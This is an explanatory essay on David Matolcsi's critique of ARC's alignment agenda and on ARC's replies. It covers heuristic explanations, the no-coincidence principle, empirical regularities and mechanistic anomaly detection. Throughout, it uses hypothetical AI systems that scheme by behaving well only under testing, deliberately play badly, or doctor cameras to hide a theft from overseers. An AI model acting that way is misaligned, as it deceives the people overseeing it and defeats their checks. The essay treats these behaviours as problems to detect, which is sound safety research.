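# David Matolcsi's "Obstacles in ARC's agenda": the objections and the replies

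## The research plan and the principle it rests on

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Its main project is to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. An automatic training process sets these numbers, and nobody can tell by reading a large network's weights why it gives the answers it does. ARC wants computers to find those reasons and then use them to catch AI systems that behave well only while someone is checking.

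David Matolcsi worked on this plan as a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In spring 2025 he published three posts about it, titled *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write. In the first post, he examines whether ARC can find the explanations it wants. In the second, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, and the third, he discusses the two uses ARC intends for them. Matolcsi was working at the European AI Office by then, and he stresses that the views are his own. He also points out that ARC's better-known evaluations team, now the separate organisation METR, was not involved in the work he describes.

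Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi offered to write a public account of its plans and the obstacles to them, and ARC encouraged him. He kept putting it off because he could never present the plans in a way that sounded right to Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people who understood them most fully. He wrote the posts only after he had left, and he warns that he never fully understood the two men's thinking and has probably misrepresented some of it. When he writes that ARC has no solution to a problem, he means that he heard no simple and clearly convincing one in a year of long conversations. ARC put a short notice on its website that lists the three posts and recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections.

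### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard illustration is a diamond in a vault. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, cameras watch the vault and a machine learning system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake in the diamond's place. In Matolcsi's version, the AI acts as well as predicts. It can keep the thieves out, or it can steal the diamond itself and doctor the cameras. Anyone who trains it by looking at the footage rewards both equally.

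The AI may well contain the information that separates the two cases, because it has to track the real diamond to doctor the cameras convincingly. Asking it is not enough, because if people grade its answers by what they see on the screen, training favours whatever answer the footage would lead them to believe. Getting a model to report the information it contains when its outputs may mislead is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A scheming model, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, poses a similar difficulty because it passes every test it recognises as one.

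ARC's answer in early 2025, as Matolcsi describes it, was to study why a model produces its outputs instead of looking only at the outputs. The plan needs a "heuristic explanation", ARC's term for a formal argument, weaker than a proof, for why a computation behaves as it does. Humans would not be able to read these explanations. ARC accepts this because a method that requires people to understand every part of a model will stop working once models are large enough.

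Researchers would first write a loss function for explanations, a formula that scores how bad a candidate explanation is. Then, while a developer trains the model, a second process would keep adjusting the explanation to bring its score down. Developers train most models by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces error, and ARC expected to build the explanation in much the same way. The extra computation has to stay at an affordable percentage of the training cost, or developers will not pay for it. By the end of training, the explanation should account for the behaviour that matters, for instance the fact that the cameras always show a diamond. (Some of what a model does simply reflects facts in its data, which complicates the question of what there is to explain.)

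ARC had two uses in mind for the finished explanation. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags cases where a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason, such as when a screen still shows a diamond that has left the vault. Low probability estimation (LPE) estimates the chance of a behaviour too rare to appear in any practical number of samples, such as a catastrophic act by a model that has passed every test so far. Either method, if it worked well enough, could expose a scheming model before it acted.

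### The no-coincidence principle

The plan assumes that the explanations exist and are short enough to find. ARC bases this on the no-coincidence principle, a conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than its statement. A neural network is a mathematical object, so the principle also applies to facts about its behaviour. If explaining a behaviour takes no more space than the behaviour itself, a search that runs alongside training might keep up with training. That last step is an additional assumption, because a short explanation, like a ten-character password, can still take a very long time to find.

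Matolcsi's central example of the principle is the twin prime conjecture. Twin primes are primes two apart, such as 17 and 19, and the conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. No one has proved it, though partial results have come closer. In early September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, a record that the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). Mathematicians had already long believed the full conjecture because of a calculation that fits on one page.

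Around a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in fourteen. If whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding up these probabilities for every n up to one million gives about 6,200 pairs of primes that differ by 2. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is almost a quarter too low.

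The mistake is the assumption of independence. If n is odd then n + 2 is odd as well, so the two numbers escape division by 2 together half the time, where independence would give a quarter. Division by 3 pulls the other way. A number n and its neighbour n + 2 both avoid the multiples of 3 only when n leaves remainder 2, which happens one time in three, while independence would give four in nine. Every prime contributes a correction of this kind, and the corrections quickly approach 1:

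| Prime | Chance that both escape division, if independent | Actual chance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 |

The corrections for all primes multiply to about 1.32, which raises the prediction to about 8,250, within one percent of the count. The corrected formula also grows without limit as the range gets longer, which is why mathematicians expect infinitely many twin primes. This is not a proof, because the larger primes might be related in some way nobody has noticed.

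ARC wants to do the same with neural networks. It would begin with a crude estimate, see it fail, identify the structure responsible, and correct the estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by an ARC researcher who speaks only for himself, gives the example of a reversible circuit, which scrambles N bits without losing information. If such circuits act like random shuffles of their 2^N possible inputs, the chance that a given circuit returns every input unchanged is one in (2^N)!, which is one in 40,320 for only three bits. If a circuit did this, something in its wiring would have to explain it. Similarly, if a trained network lands many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, training must have put some structure there. ARC accepts that heuristic arguments can fail, but holds that when one does, a better argument exists that accounts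 for the failure.

Matolcsi doubts the principle, though he grants that it might be true. One of his objections is that there is no formal language for stating it. Proofs have formal languages that let software check them, but heuristic arguments have been around for a very long time without anything comparable, and he thinks creating such a language would be a revolution in mathematics. In his view, ARC's attempts, chiefly a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, had made little progress. By early 2025, ARC had given this work lower priority than questions closer to neural networks.

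The missing language also makes the principle hard to test, because "not much longer than its statement" means little until someone defines how to measure length. People at ARC argued about the Basel problem (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6) and Jacobi's four-square theorem, which counts the ways to write a number as a sum of four squares. Matolcsi remained unconvinced that the simplest explanations of these facts are as simple as the facts, and nobody had a definition that could settle the question. Later work has not removed this objection. The best guess in ARC's overview is that certain kinds of compression are the right way to communicate structure, but the overview also concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and calls continued failure here a "huge red flag".

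### The Hadamard conjecture

The Hadamard conjecture is the case that worries Matolcsi most. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the size must be a multiple of four, and the conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. People at ARC looked for a simple argument for it and could not find one.

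The kind of calculation that works so well for twin primes gives the wrong answer here. A 16 by 16 grid has 2^256 possible fillings and 120 pairs of rows, and two random rows of that length agree in exactly half their places with probability of about 0.196. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of size 16 would be 2^256 × 0.196^120, which is less than one in ten million, and the expected number for larger sizes is far smaller. Yet one is easy to build. Putting four copies of a Hadamard matrix in a square and reversing all the signs in one copy gives a Hadamard matrix of twice the size. This method, due to the nineteenth-century mathematician James Joseph Sylvester, produces the sizes that are powers of two. A construction from prime numbers produces many others, and together the two cover every possible size below 92. From 92 up, they leave gaps that mathematicians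 have had to fill one at a time, often by computer.

Many of those gaps were filled in 2026. For about twenty years the smallest unsettled size had been 668. On 12 August Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two collaborators announced matrices for that size and for the eleven others still missing below 2,000. They had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and Nechita (2026) complains in *New Hadamard matrices* that they did not explain how they found the matrices. In *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) verified all twelve and built matrices for sixteen more sizes. They list 95 sizes up to 10,000 for which no matrix is known, the smallest of which is 2,396. The conjecture was still open as of October 2026.

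The new matrices are far from random. At size 668, four sequences of 166 signs generate the whole grid of 446,224 entries apart from a narrow border. That explains the structure of this one matrix, but not why suitable signs should exist at every size. One of the more orderly constructions, which puts four symmetric blocks in a fixed arrangement, is known to fail for some block sizes, including 35. Egan and colleagues mention another that is conjectured to always work, and a proof that it does would prove the whole conjecture.

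Matolcsi concluded that ARC is committed to believing either that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation which everyone has missed, and he called this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on. The results of 2026 make it slightly more awkward, because they showed that twelve previously unresolved sizes are possible without making the general reason any clearer. If no explanation exists, the principle is false as a statement about all of mathematics, but the damage to ARC's plan would be limited, because the plan only needs explanations for the behaviour of trained networks.

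### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising backup. He says the approach's success depends mainly on two bets.

One bet is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Christiano's examples are simulated billiard balls that drift towards one side of the table and a search algorithm that succeeds 99% of the time when someone expected 1%. Such results often surprise people, but he argues that in essentially every case they have eventually understood the mechanism well enough to predict the result approximately. Machine learning is the exception so far. GPT-5.6 solves a high proportion of randomly generated maths problems, and the only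 way to learn the proportion is to run the model and count. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from other computations only in size, and he considers this bet very likely to be correct.

The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, and ARC hopes that it can find the explanations as well. Christiano gives this less than even odds. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already named the search for explanations as the most likely main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be tractable. There is little evidence from practice, and in the discussion under Christiano's announcement, ARC's side concedes that it cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

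So Matolcsi's doubts about Hadamard matrices concern the bet that Christiano feels safest about. Matolcsi's broader complaint is that ARC is trying to build something enormous and has almost none of it yet. That complaint concerns the other bet, on which the two men disagree less than their overall odds suggest.

Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious agenda works at "~0%", where working means producing a principled, scalable solution to a significant part of the alignment problem. He sets no deadline. He admits that the figure may sound overconfident, and adds that with stakes this high he would have talked himself into staying at ARC if he had given any larger number. The figure is therefore partly a refusal to let a small chance of an enormous benefit decide his career. It also excludes a lesser success he thinks fairly likely, that the research will produce some useful empirical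 technique along the way.

Matolcsi's 10–20% is a second-hand figure, the chance of success that he understood ARC's staff to give the ambitious plans during his time there, and it has no deadline. Christiano's figure is much more specific. He gives a roughly 10% chance that ARC will do three things before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete: find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions about a model's behaviour that no feasible amount of sampling could answer. This is not the chance that ARC solves alignment. He expects success to cut the risk of an AI takeover "by a lot". After allowing for the likelihood of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will lower that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example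 from 20% to 19.6%.

Because of the deadline and the three conditions, the drop from 10–20% to 10% does not show that ARC has lost confidence. Christiano and Matolcsi still disagree, since a deadline could only lower Matolcsi's estimate. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

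## What has to be explained and what can be taken as given

The objection that Matolcsi fears most would stand even if every mathematical fact had a short explanation. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in the 2008 election and the events that led up to it, but none of that history is inside the network. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore takes as given that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text. Matolcsi calls this kind of fact about the data an empirical regularity.

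He builds his main argument on this example:

1. Some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model.
2. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some facts as given.
3. If "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" can be one of those facts, a scheming model passes and nobody has explained anything.
4. ARC therefore needs a line between the two kinds of fact, or a loss function that does the work of a line.
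5. Nobody knows how to draw the line or write the loss function.

Matolcsi came to see this as perhaps the central question of the agenda. When his colleagues got stuck on a problem elsewhere in the plan, they often agreed to return to it once they had dealt with empirical regularities, but they were making little progress on those.

### Apples and the Moon

In early 2025 ARC planned to have the loss function score how important each thing was to explain, rather than draw an explicit line between what has to be explained and what can be taken as given. The search for explanations would have a fixed amount of compute and would find the easiest and most important pieces first. ARC hoped that by the time the compute ran out, the search would have covered every part of the model's behaviour that could hide deception. Deciding what to use the compute on is the problem of capacity allocation.

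This requires a very particular formal language. "Obama" following "Barack" has to work almost like an axiom in it, so that the search gains nothing by looking for a deeper explanation. But "the model behaves nicely in tests" has to break down easily into smaller claims, for instance that the model wants power and that pretending to be nice is a good way to get it, if those are the real reasons. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for such a language and doubted that one could exist.

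He illustrates the danger with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts but contains no theory that connects them. By most intuitive standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A loss function that rewards good explanations might therefore push the search to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This kind of work can use unlimited computation, so the search might exhaust its budget before reaching anything to do with deception.

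One possible repair is to explain only the model's thinking and take its knowledge of the world as given. Matolcsi doubts that the two can be cleanly separated. Some knowledge of the world also matters for safety, since estimating how likely a signal for a coup is to appear after deployment requires explaining the model's predictions about deployment. And a model's thinking probably has unexplained parts, as human psychology does, and a search for explanations could get stuck on these just as it could on physics.

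The remaining option is to look only for explanations that the model itself has. Matolcsi worries that this treats the model too much like a person. At the time, ARC was studying tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it makes no sense to ask what such a network understands. ARC also considered working backwards from an assumed program that recognises catastrophes, but it had no method for tracing the program's outputs back to the relevant parts of the model.

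### Gradient descent as a precedent

In the discussion under the post, a defender of the plan argued that ordinary training already deals with this problem. A language model has no room to store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, so it has to learn a more general rule. It also has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". The developer sets up the learning problem but doesn't specify which facts to treat in which way, and gradient descent reaches sensible trade-offs by lowering the loss. A loss function for explanations would only need to run parallel to this process and take as given whatever training takes as given. The commenter expected this to expose deception, because a deceptive model deceives on purpose, so training does not store "the model acts deceptively" as a brute fact.

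Matolcsi was still not convinced. He thinks of deep learning as roughly a preference for simple models that fit the data, so in theory it doesn't surprise him that training allocates capacity well, though in practice it still surprises him very much. But a preference for simplicity does not necessarily get rid of scheming. The search for explanations has to reliably explain scheming, although doing so neither improves the model's performance nor makes anything simpler, and it has to leave out everything else that is irrelevant to performance. The precedent of gradient descent makes it plausible that an economical explanation exists, but gives little reason to think it will mention the scheming.

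### A smaller goal and a formal world

An ARC researcher defended the work by proposing a smaller goal: a formal framework for heuristic arguments that is good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought this would probably be very useful, whether or not the specific plans for catching misaligned models worked out. Matolcsi agreed that it would be exciting but did not think it avoided the problem. He argued that a method for arbitrary networks has to handle empirical regularities, and he strongly suspected that even a method for a range of simple algorithmic networks would need something similar. He asked for an example of a goal that avoids the problem and would still have many applications.

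After discussing it with others, the researcher wrote that "you are basically right that we can't avoid the question" in any realistic alignment application, because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real data. The researcher could find only one exception, estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and did not consider it especially compelling. The researcher still wanted to work on explanations first, because having them would make the problem of empirical regularities more concrete, but agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

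Another commenter raised the possibility of making the whole question formal. In the version Matolcsi describes, a generative network turns random noise into realistic inputs, the model acts on them, and another network classifies each action as catastrophic or not. How often actions are classified as catastrophic is then a purely mathematical question. Matolcsi objected that this does not work for a model that searches the web or talks to people. He also expected the search to waste effort explaining why the generative network produces the inputs it does, information that the model under study never needed.

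The commenter replied that if explaining a network takes little compute compared with training it, the same should be true of the generative network. Matolcsi accepted that the compute was not a separate problem, but said that the proposal only moves the original problem to the generative network. That network has learned the connection between "Barack" and "Obama" from real data, so someone still has to explain its behaviour.

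### The 2026 reply

In 2026 someone who was "back at ARC", apparently Christiano, wrote a long reply to the post. He thinks ARC now has much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions, but doesn't know whether Matolcsi will find them more comforting.

In 2025 ARC was prepared to treat even some purely logical facts as inexplicable, such as the rule of thumb that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano agrees that this was worrying. If the value of a queen can be accepted without explanation, so can "the model tells the truth". ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a closed computation. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to derive that figure by analysis, more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. ARC would rely on empirical regularities only when the inputs come from an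 unknown source, such as the public typing into a chatbot.

The plan for capacity allocation also changed. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X|π), which estimates a quantity X, such as a model's success rate, given an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where m is the amount of computation available for the estimate. π can be empty for a network with random weights, which has no structure to explain, but it has to describe any structure that training puts into the network. For a network with a trillion parameters (weights), ARC hopes to learn a single π of roughly the same size during training that makes it possible to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need another n bits of advice. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that only an algorithm has to read π.

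A network's behaviour also has many unimportant details with no pattern. These stay out of π, and the estimator captures more of them as m grows. Nobody has to decide in advance whether to give deception more of the budget than gravity, because π should cover all the structure that training created, including any deception. It should not include a theory of gravity that the network never learned. This answers the example of the apples and the Moon well, but it means ARC has to explain all the learned structure, whereas in 2025 it hoped to explain just the parts of a model that could hide deception. Christiano grants that the agenda looks "a lot more ambitious" as a result.

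The form of π is still mostly guesswork. ARC's overview gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without training data. A short program containing the rules and the learning procedure, plus a random seed, could in principle reproduce the whole network, but running it means repeating the training. The overview suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but quicker to run.

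### Learning the data and explaining the machine

For real-world data, ARC wants to learn facts about the inputs from samples, take those facts as given, and then derive the network's behaviour from its weights. ARC's overview argues that trusting samples is much safer for the inputs than for the model, because gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Natural data hasn't been optimised this way, although someone could deliberately poison it.

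In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre, though internet text follows no such simple curve. The usual way to estimate the model's average output is to run the model on T samples and take the mean. ARC would use the samples only to estimate the centre, then calculate the average over the whole curve from the model's weights. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T with both methods, but it is smaller by a constant factor with ARC's.

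ARC still needs a reason to exclude "this model always behaves nicely" from the facts about the data. Christiano relies on a preference for simpler facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny set of parameters, while "model M always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as M, because stating it requires a description of M. It could in principle be a fact about the data, if someone drew inputs at random and threw away every one on which M would misbehave, but no reasonable learning process would settle on such a complicated hypothesis. ARC wants to derive the model's performance from a huge collection of small facts that correspond very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters.

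Some data have no explanation shorter than the data themselves, as when every x is paired with a randomly chosen y. Christiano replies that misalignment requires interesting internal computation, such as planning and inference, and that the behaviour of a model that does this follows from more than the data.

Matolcsi asked for a line between what has to be explained and what can be taken as given. This replaces that line with a preference, and gives a definite reason for treating "Obama" and "nice" differently. Christiano acknowledges that the capacity allocation problem remains when modelling data, because someone has to decide which facts about the world to learn. He would like these to be roughly the facts the model has learned, and proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. This is close to the earlier argument from gradient descent, but Matolcsi's answer to that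 argument has less force here, because scheming is part of the network's computation and π has to account for it anyway. The proposal then depends on whether ARC can find such a complete π.

ARC has hardly tested any of this. In its overview, ARC says it has spent "very little time" on real data, though it now sees a series of bounded technical questions where it previously had no approach. Christiano feels good about this part and thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail on closed computations, which involve no empirical regularities. Matolcsi thanked him for the update and replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage constructively.

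### Tools, goals and pre-training

Many AI systems run code in a Python interpreter, search the web or talk to people. Explaining why such a system succeeds requires explaining why the interpreter works, what is on the web and how people behave, and the model's weights cannot contain all of that. ARC answered in 2025 that the explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with ARC's other requirement, that the explanation account for the system's actual success and not for its beliefs about its success. In his 2026 reply, Christiano keeps the requirement to explain actual success and treats "the calculator gives accurate results" as one more fact to learn about the environment, so this problem becomes part of modelling data.

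Explanations that cite an agent's goals are harder to deal with. Matolcsi expects to find food in the shop in the morning because the staff are competent and stacking shelves is their job. He does not need to know where they buy the food. There is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents. But the explanation "the AI guarding the vault is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies equally to an AI that protects the diamond and one that doctors the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work.

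Christiano agrees about the second AI. An aligned AI would be uncertain whether the system it had built was aligned, and ARC offers no guarantee about later generations, only alignment techniques that automated researchers could use as well as human ones. He addresses goals more directly in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*. If a chess model were not "trying" to win certain games, ARC's tools would give it a lower chance of winning them, because the explanation would include the mechanisms through which trying leads to winning. The tools would never report that the model was not trying. This could replace talk of goals for the model under study, but the shop staff can't be analyzed in the same way.

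The explanation also has to start very early, in pre-training, when developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text. This stage probably still takes up most of the computation. If the explanation grows alongside the model, it has to begin by explaining why the model predicts text well, and be general enough to become an explanation of the diamond footage later. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since the model's own abilities carry over in the same way, but he finds it daunting. He adds that if a company is only refining a model it pre-trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask the company to start again from scratch.

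In its overview, ARC argues for watching a network's training from the start and recording each new structure as it forms. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a finished network were scrambled like this, analysing its weights would be hopeless.

### Networks small enough to explain

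None of these complications apply to a network that performs a simple algorithm on random numbers. The network and the task are both algorithms, so if they agree on 85% of inputs, that is a purely mathematical fact. ARC turned to such networks partly to postpone the question of empirical regularities, and Matolcsi feared that this would side-step the problems that worried him. But he said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if one method could explain several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, and hopeful that it could extend to realistic cases. If ARC managed only one task, he would still be impressed, but he would want to see the details before changing his view much.

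In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It counts an estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation if the estimate comes from reasoning about the weights and not from trial runs. In practice ARC checks whether the estimate is at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Full understanding is a stricter standard. The surprising things that had to be checked for the explanation, plus the surprises it leaves over, must total no more bits than the optimisation that went into selecting the weights.

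| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full, roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial, with no competitive estimate |

The smallest network chooses between two numbers, x₀ and x₁, according to the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions of the plane the input is in. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network errs only when the numbers are almost equal. That gives an error rate of about one in 2π × 2¹¹, or one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The checks add up to about 40 bits of surprise, plausibly the amount that training put in.

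The number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper, so this method soon becomes useless. For the 32-parameter network, ARC could still reduce the work by using approximate symmetries. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons that update after each number, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. Several compute the largest number so far with one particular number left out. This helps with the task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and ARC's approximations are less accurate for the more complicated neurons. ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough".

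Several readers took up the challenge. One found that the network gets every answer right if all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, which is a good clue but not an estimate of its accuracy. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, another commenter, whose code is private, claimed to have an exact account of all the network's errors. The commenter's figure exactly matches a sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Sampling has random error, so this agreement suggests that the account sorts errors found by sampling rather than predicting them independently.

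ARC has not passed Matolcsi's test. Its two successes are analyses done by hand, both on the same task. Its more general methods so far are for networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. Christiano says that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone, and he admits that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks. This is compatible with the result for 10 parameters because he is looking for methods that could scale to the largest models, which checking every region by hand could not do.

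## Detecting when a model acts for unusual reasons

Even if ARC could find explanations of trained models, it would still have to use them for something. With mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), it hopes to catch a model misbehaving without knowing in advance what the misbehaviour will look like. For the diamond in the vault, the plan has four steps:

1. Collect a large and varied set of trusted cases, in which the cameras showed the diamond and nobody had tampered with them.
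2. Find an explanation of why the cameras showed the diamond. Because the diamond really was there each time, the explanation will involve the diamond staying in the vault.
3. In each new case where the cameras should show the diamond, compare the explanation with the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.
4. Raise an alarm if the explanation does not cover the new case.

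ARC's original 2022 proposal gives the example of a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but not for the usual reason, which is that light keeps bouncing off an undisturbed arrangement of atoms.

A realistic explanation will have many parts, some of which may describe tampering, and the proposal allows for this. Suppose the cameras showed the diamond because nobody tried to steal it in 97% of the trusted cases, because guards stopped a thief in 2.9%, and because of a camera fault in 0.1%. Researchers may not know which of these reasons is bad, but they may be confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.2% of cases. They consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% of the trusted cases, and raise an alarm if any such set fails to cover the new case. A set can leave out the camera fault but neither of the other two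 reasons, so only the camera fault triggers the alarm. The method fails if there are a thousand equally common reasons, because a set can then leave out any one of them, so every case triggers the alarm. ARC thought such false alarms could be managed, for instance by making the set of trusted cases cleaner and the threshold stricter.

### Safe distillation and the catastrophe detector

ARC often worked on an easier problem, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. A trusted model T gives good answers but needs a very long time to reason about each one. Developers train a smarter model U to give the same answers much faster, but worry that U is scheming and will stop cooperating once deployed. The task, which ARC calls safe distillation, is to notice when U's answer differs from the one T would have given, without running T and in about the time U takes. This could be possible because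 U learned to solve the same problems, so its activations may contain the right answer even when it outputs a wrong one.

Safe distillation is a special case of a broader assumption, that researchers have a catastrophe detector. This is a program that reliably judges whether an action is catastrophic but is too slow to run on every action. If it were fast, developers could use it to filter U's actions and would not need the rest of the plan. A weaker, trusted model with plenty of time to think might serve as the detector. ARC thought someone might really build one, but mostly wanted to assume it for now and drop the assumption later.

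The detector was supposed to help with capacity allocation, the problem of deciding what a limited explanation should cover. U followed by the detector is one computation, and the fact to explain is that it almost never outputs "catastrophic". ARC hoped to work backwards from that output, through the detector, to the parts of U that affect it. The search for an explanation could then ignore the rest of U.

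Matolcsi tests this on chess. T is a program that finds the best move by searching every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, and U is a strong trained player. The two often choose the same move. To catch U deliberately playing badly, the detector needs an explanation of why they usually agree. ARC vaguely expected this explanation to match parts of U to parts of T. Matolcsi can't imagine what these parts would be, since a trained player's activations don't resemble an exhaustive search.

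Matolcsi finds more realistic cases similarly hopeless. U may answer in a single pass through its network while T writes out a long chain of reasoning, and it is unclear how to match the two. If T and U can search the web or consult people, the reason they agree depends partly on what is on the web, and the explanation again has to take facts about the world as given. He concludes that a slow, trusted model clarifies what an anomaly is but does little to help find one. This worried him because most of ARC's theoretical work in his last months there assumed a catastrophe detector.

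The chess case is less of a problem for ARC's current plan, under which a chess program's calculated chance of winning should fall whenever it stops trying to win. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano adds that researchers should be able to see which changes to the program would make it stop trying less often. This requires a complete explanation of a chess network, but not matching the program to an exhaustive search.

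### What counts as the usual reason

Outside safe distillation, no T defines the right answer, and the detector can rely only on the trusted cases. In Matolcsi's example, none of these cases involved nanobots, but after deployment a robber sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. The question is whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would count camera tampering as unusual and a nanobot battle based on new physics as normal.

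ARC anticipated this problem in its 2022 proposal, warning that if nobody attempts a robbery in the trusted cases, the detector may flag a clever defence as readily as tampering. Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that something as strange as the nanobots would probably cause a false alarm, but they disagreed with him about how often false alarms would happen. He suspected that a slightly different type of drill would be enough to cause one, while they expected it would take something much more outlandish. Matolcsi is not sure this was a meaningful disagreement, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, lists false positives in MAD among the objections that concern him most.

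Mark Xu defended the more optimistic view in an interview with Filan (2023). An AI that has learned to add will use the same method on numbers larger than any it has seen, and Xu hopes this would not count as an anomaly. Likewise, an AI journalist could report on an unexpected coup the way it reports everything else, and the detector should react only if the AI started making things up. Filan objected that a description general enough to cover all of an AI's responses to new problems might also cover waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

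Xu thinks the problem is much easier if new cases come from the same source as past ones. If an AI has behaved well in a million trusted cases, the detector can flag every mechanism that didn't appear in them and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million new cases. But this assumes that the same harmless mechanisms keep recurring. If there were a billion equally common ones, a million cases would reveal at most a tenth of a percent of them, and almost every new case would set off the alarm.

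The opposite error is also possible, because two different mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which takes a number n and a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few numbers that are not prime, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who knew only this test could not tell 561 from a prime, just as someone who sees only the camera footage cannot tell a hidden theft from a safe diamond.

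Better tests do separate the two kinds of number, and every pair of clearly different mechanisms that ARC knew of had a known efficient test. But the Fermat test gives little hint of how to find the better ones. Christiano guessed perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If that claim is false, other approaches to alignment are in trouble as well, because no amount of insight into a model helps without an efficient test for tampering.

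### Half-finished tampering

To fix false alarms, ARC proposes that the detector check only the link between the diamond and the cameras. ARC observes that people want the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but don't care why it is still in the vault. A wall, a nanobot battle or a chess game against the devil (Filan's example) would all be acceptable reasons for it still being there.

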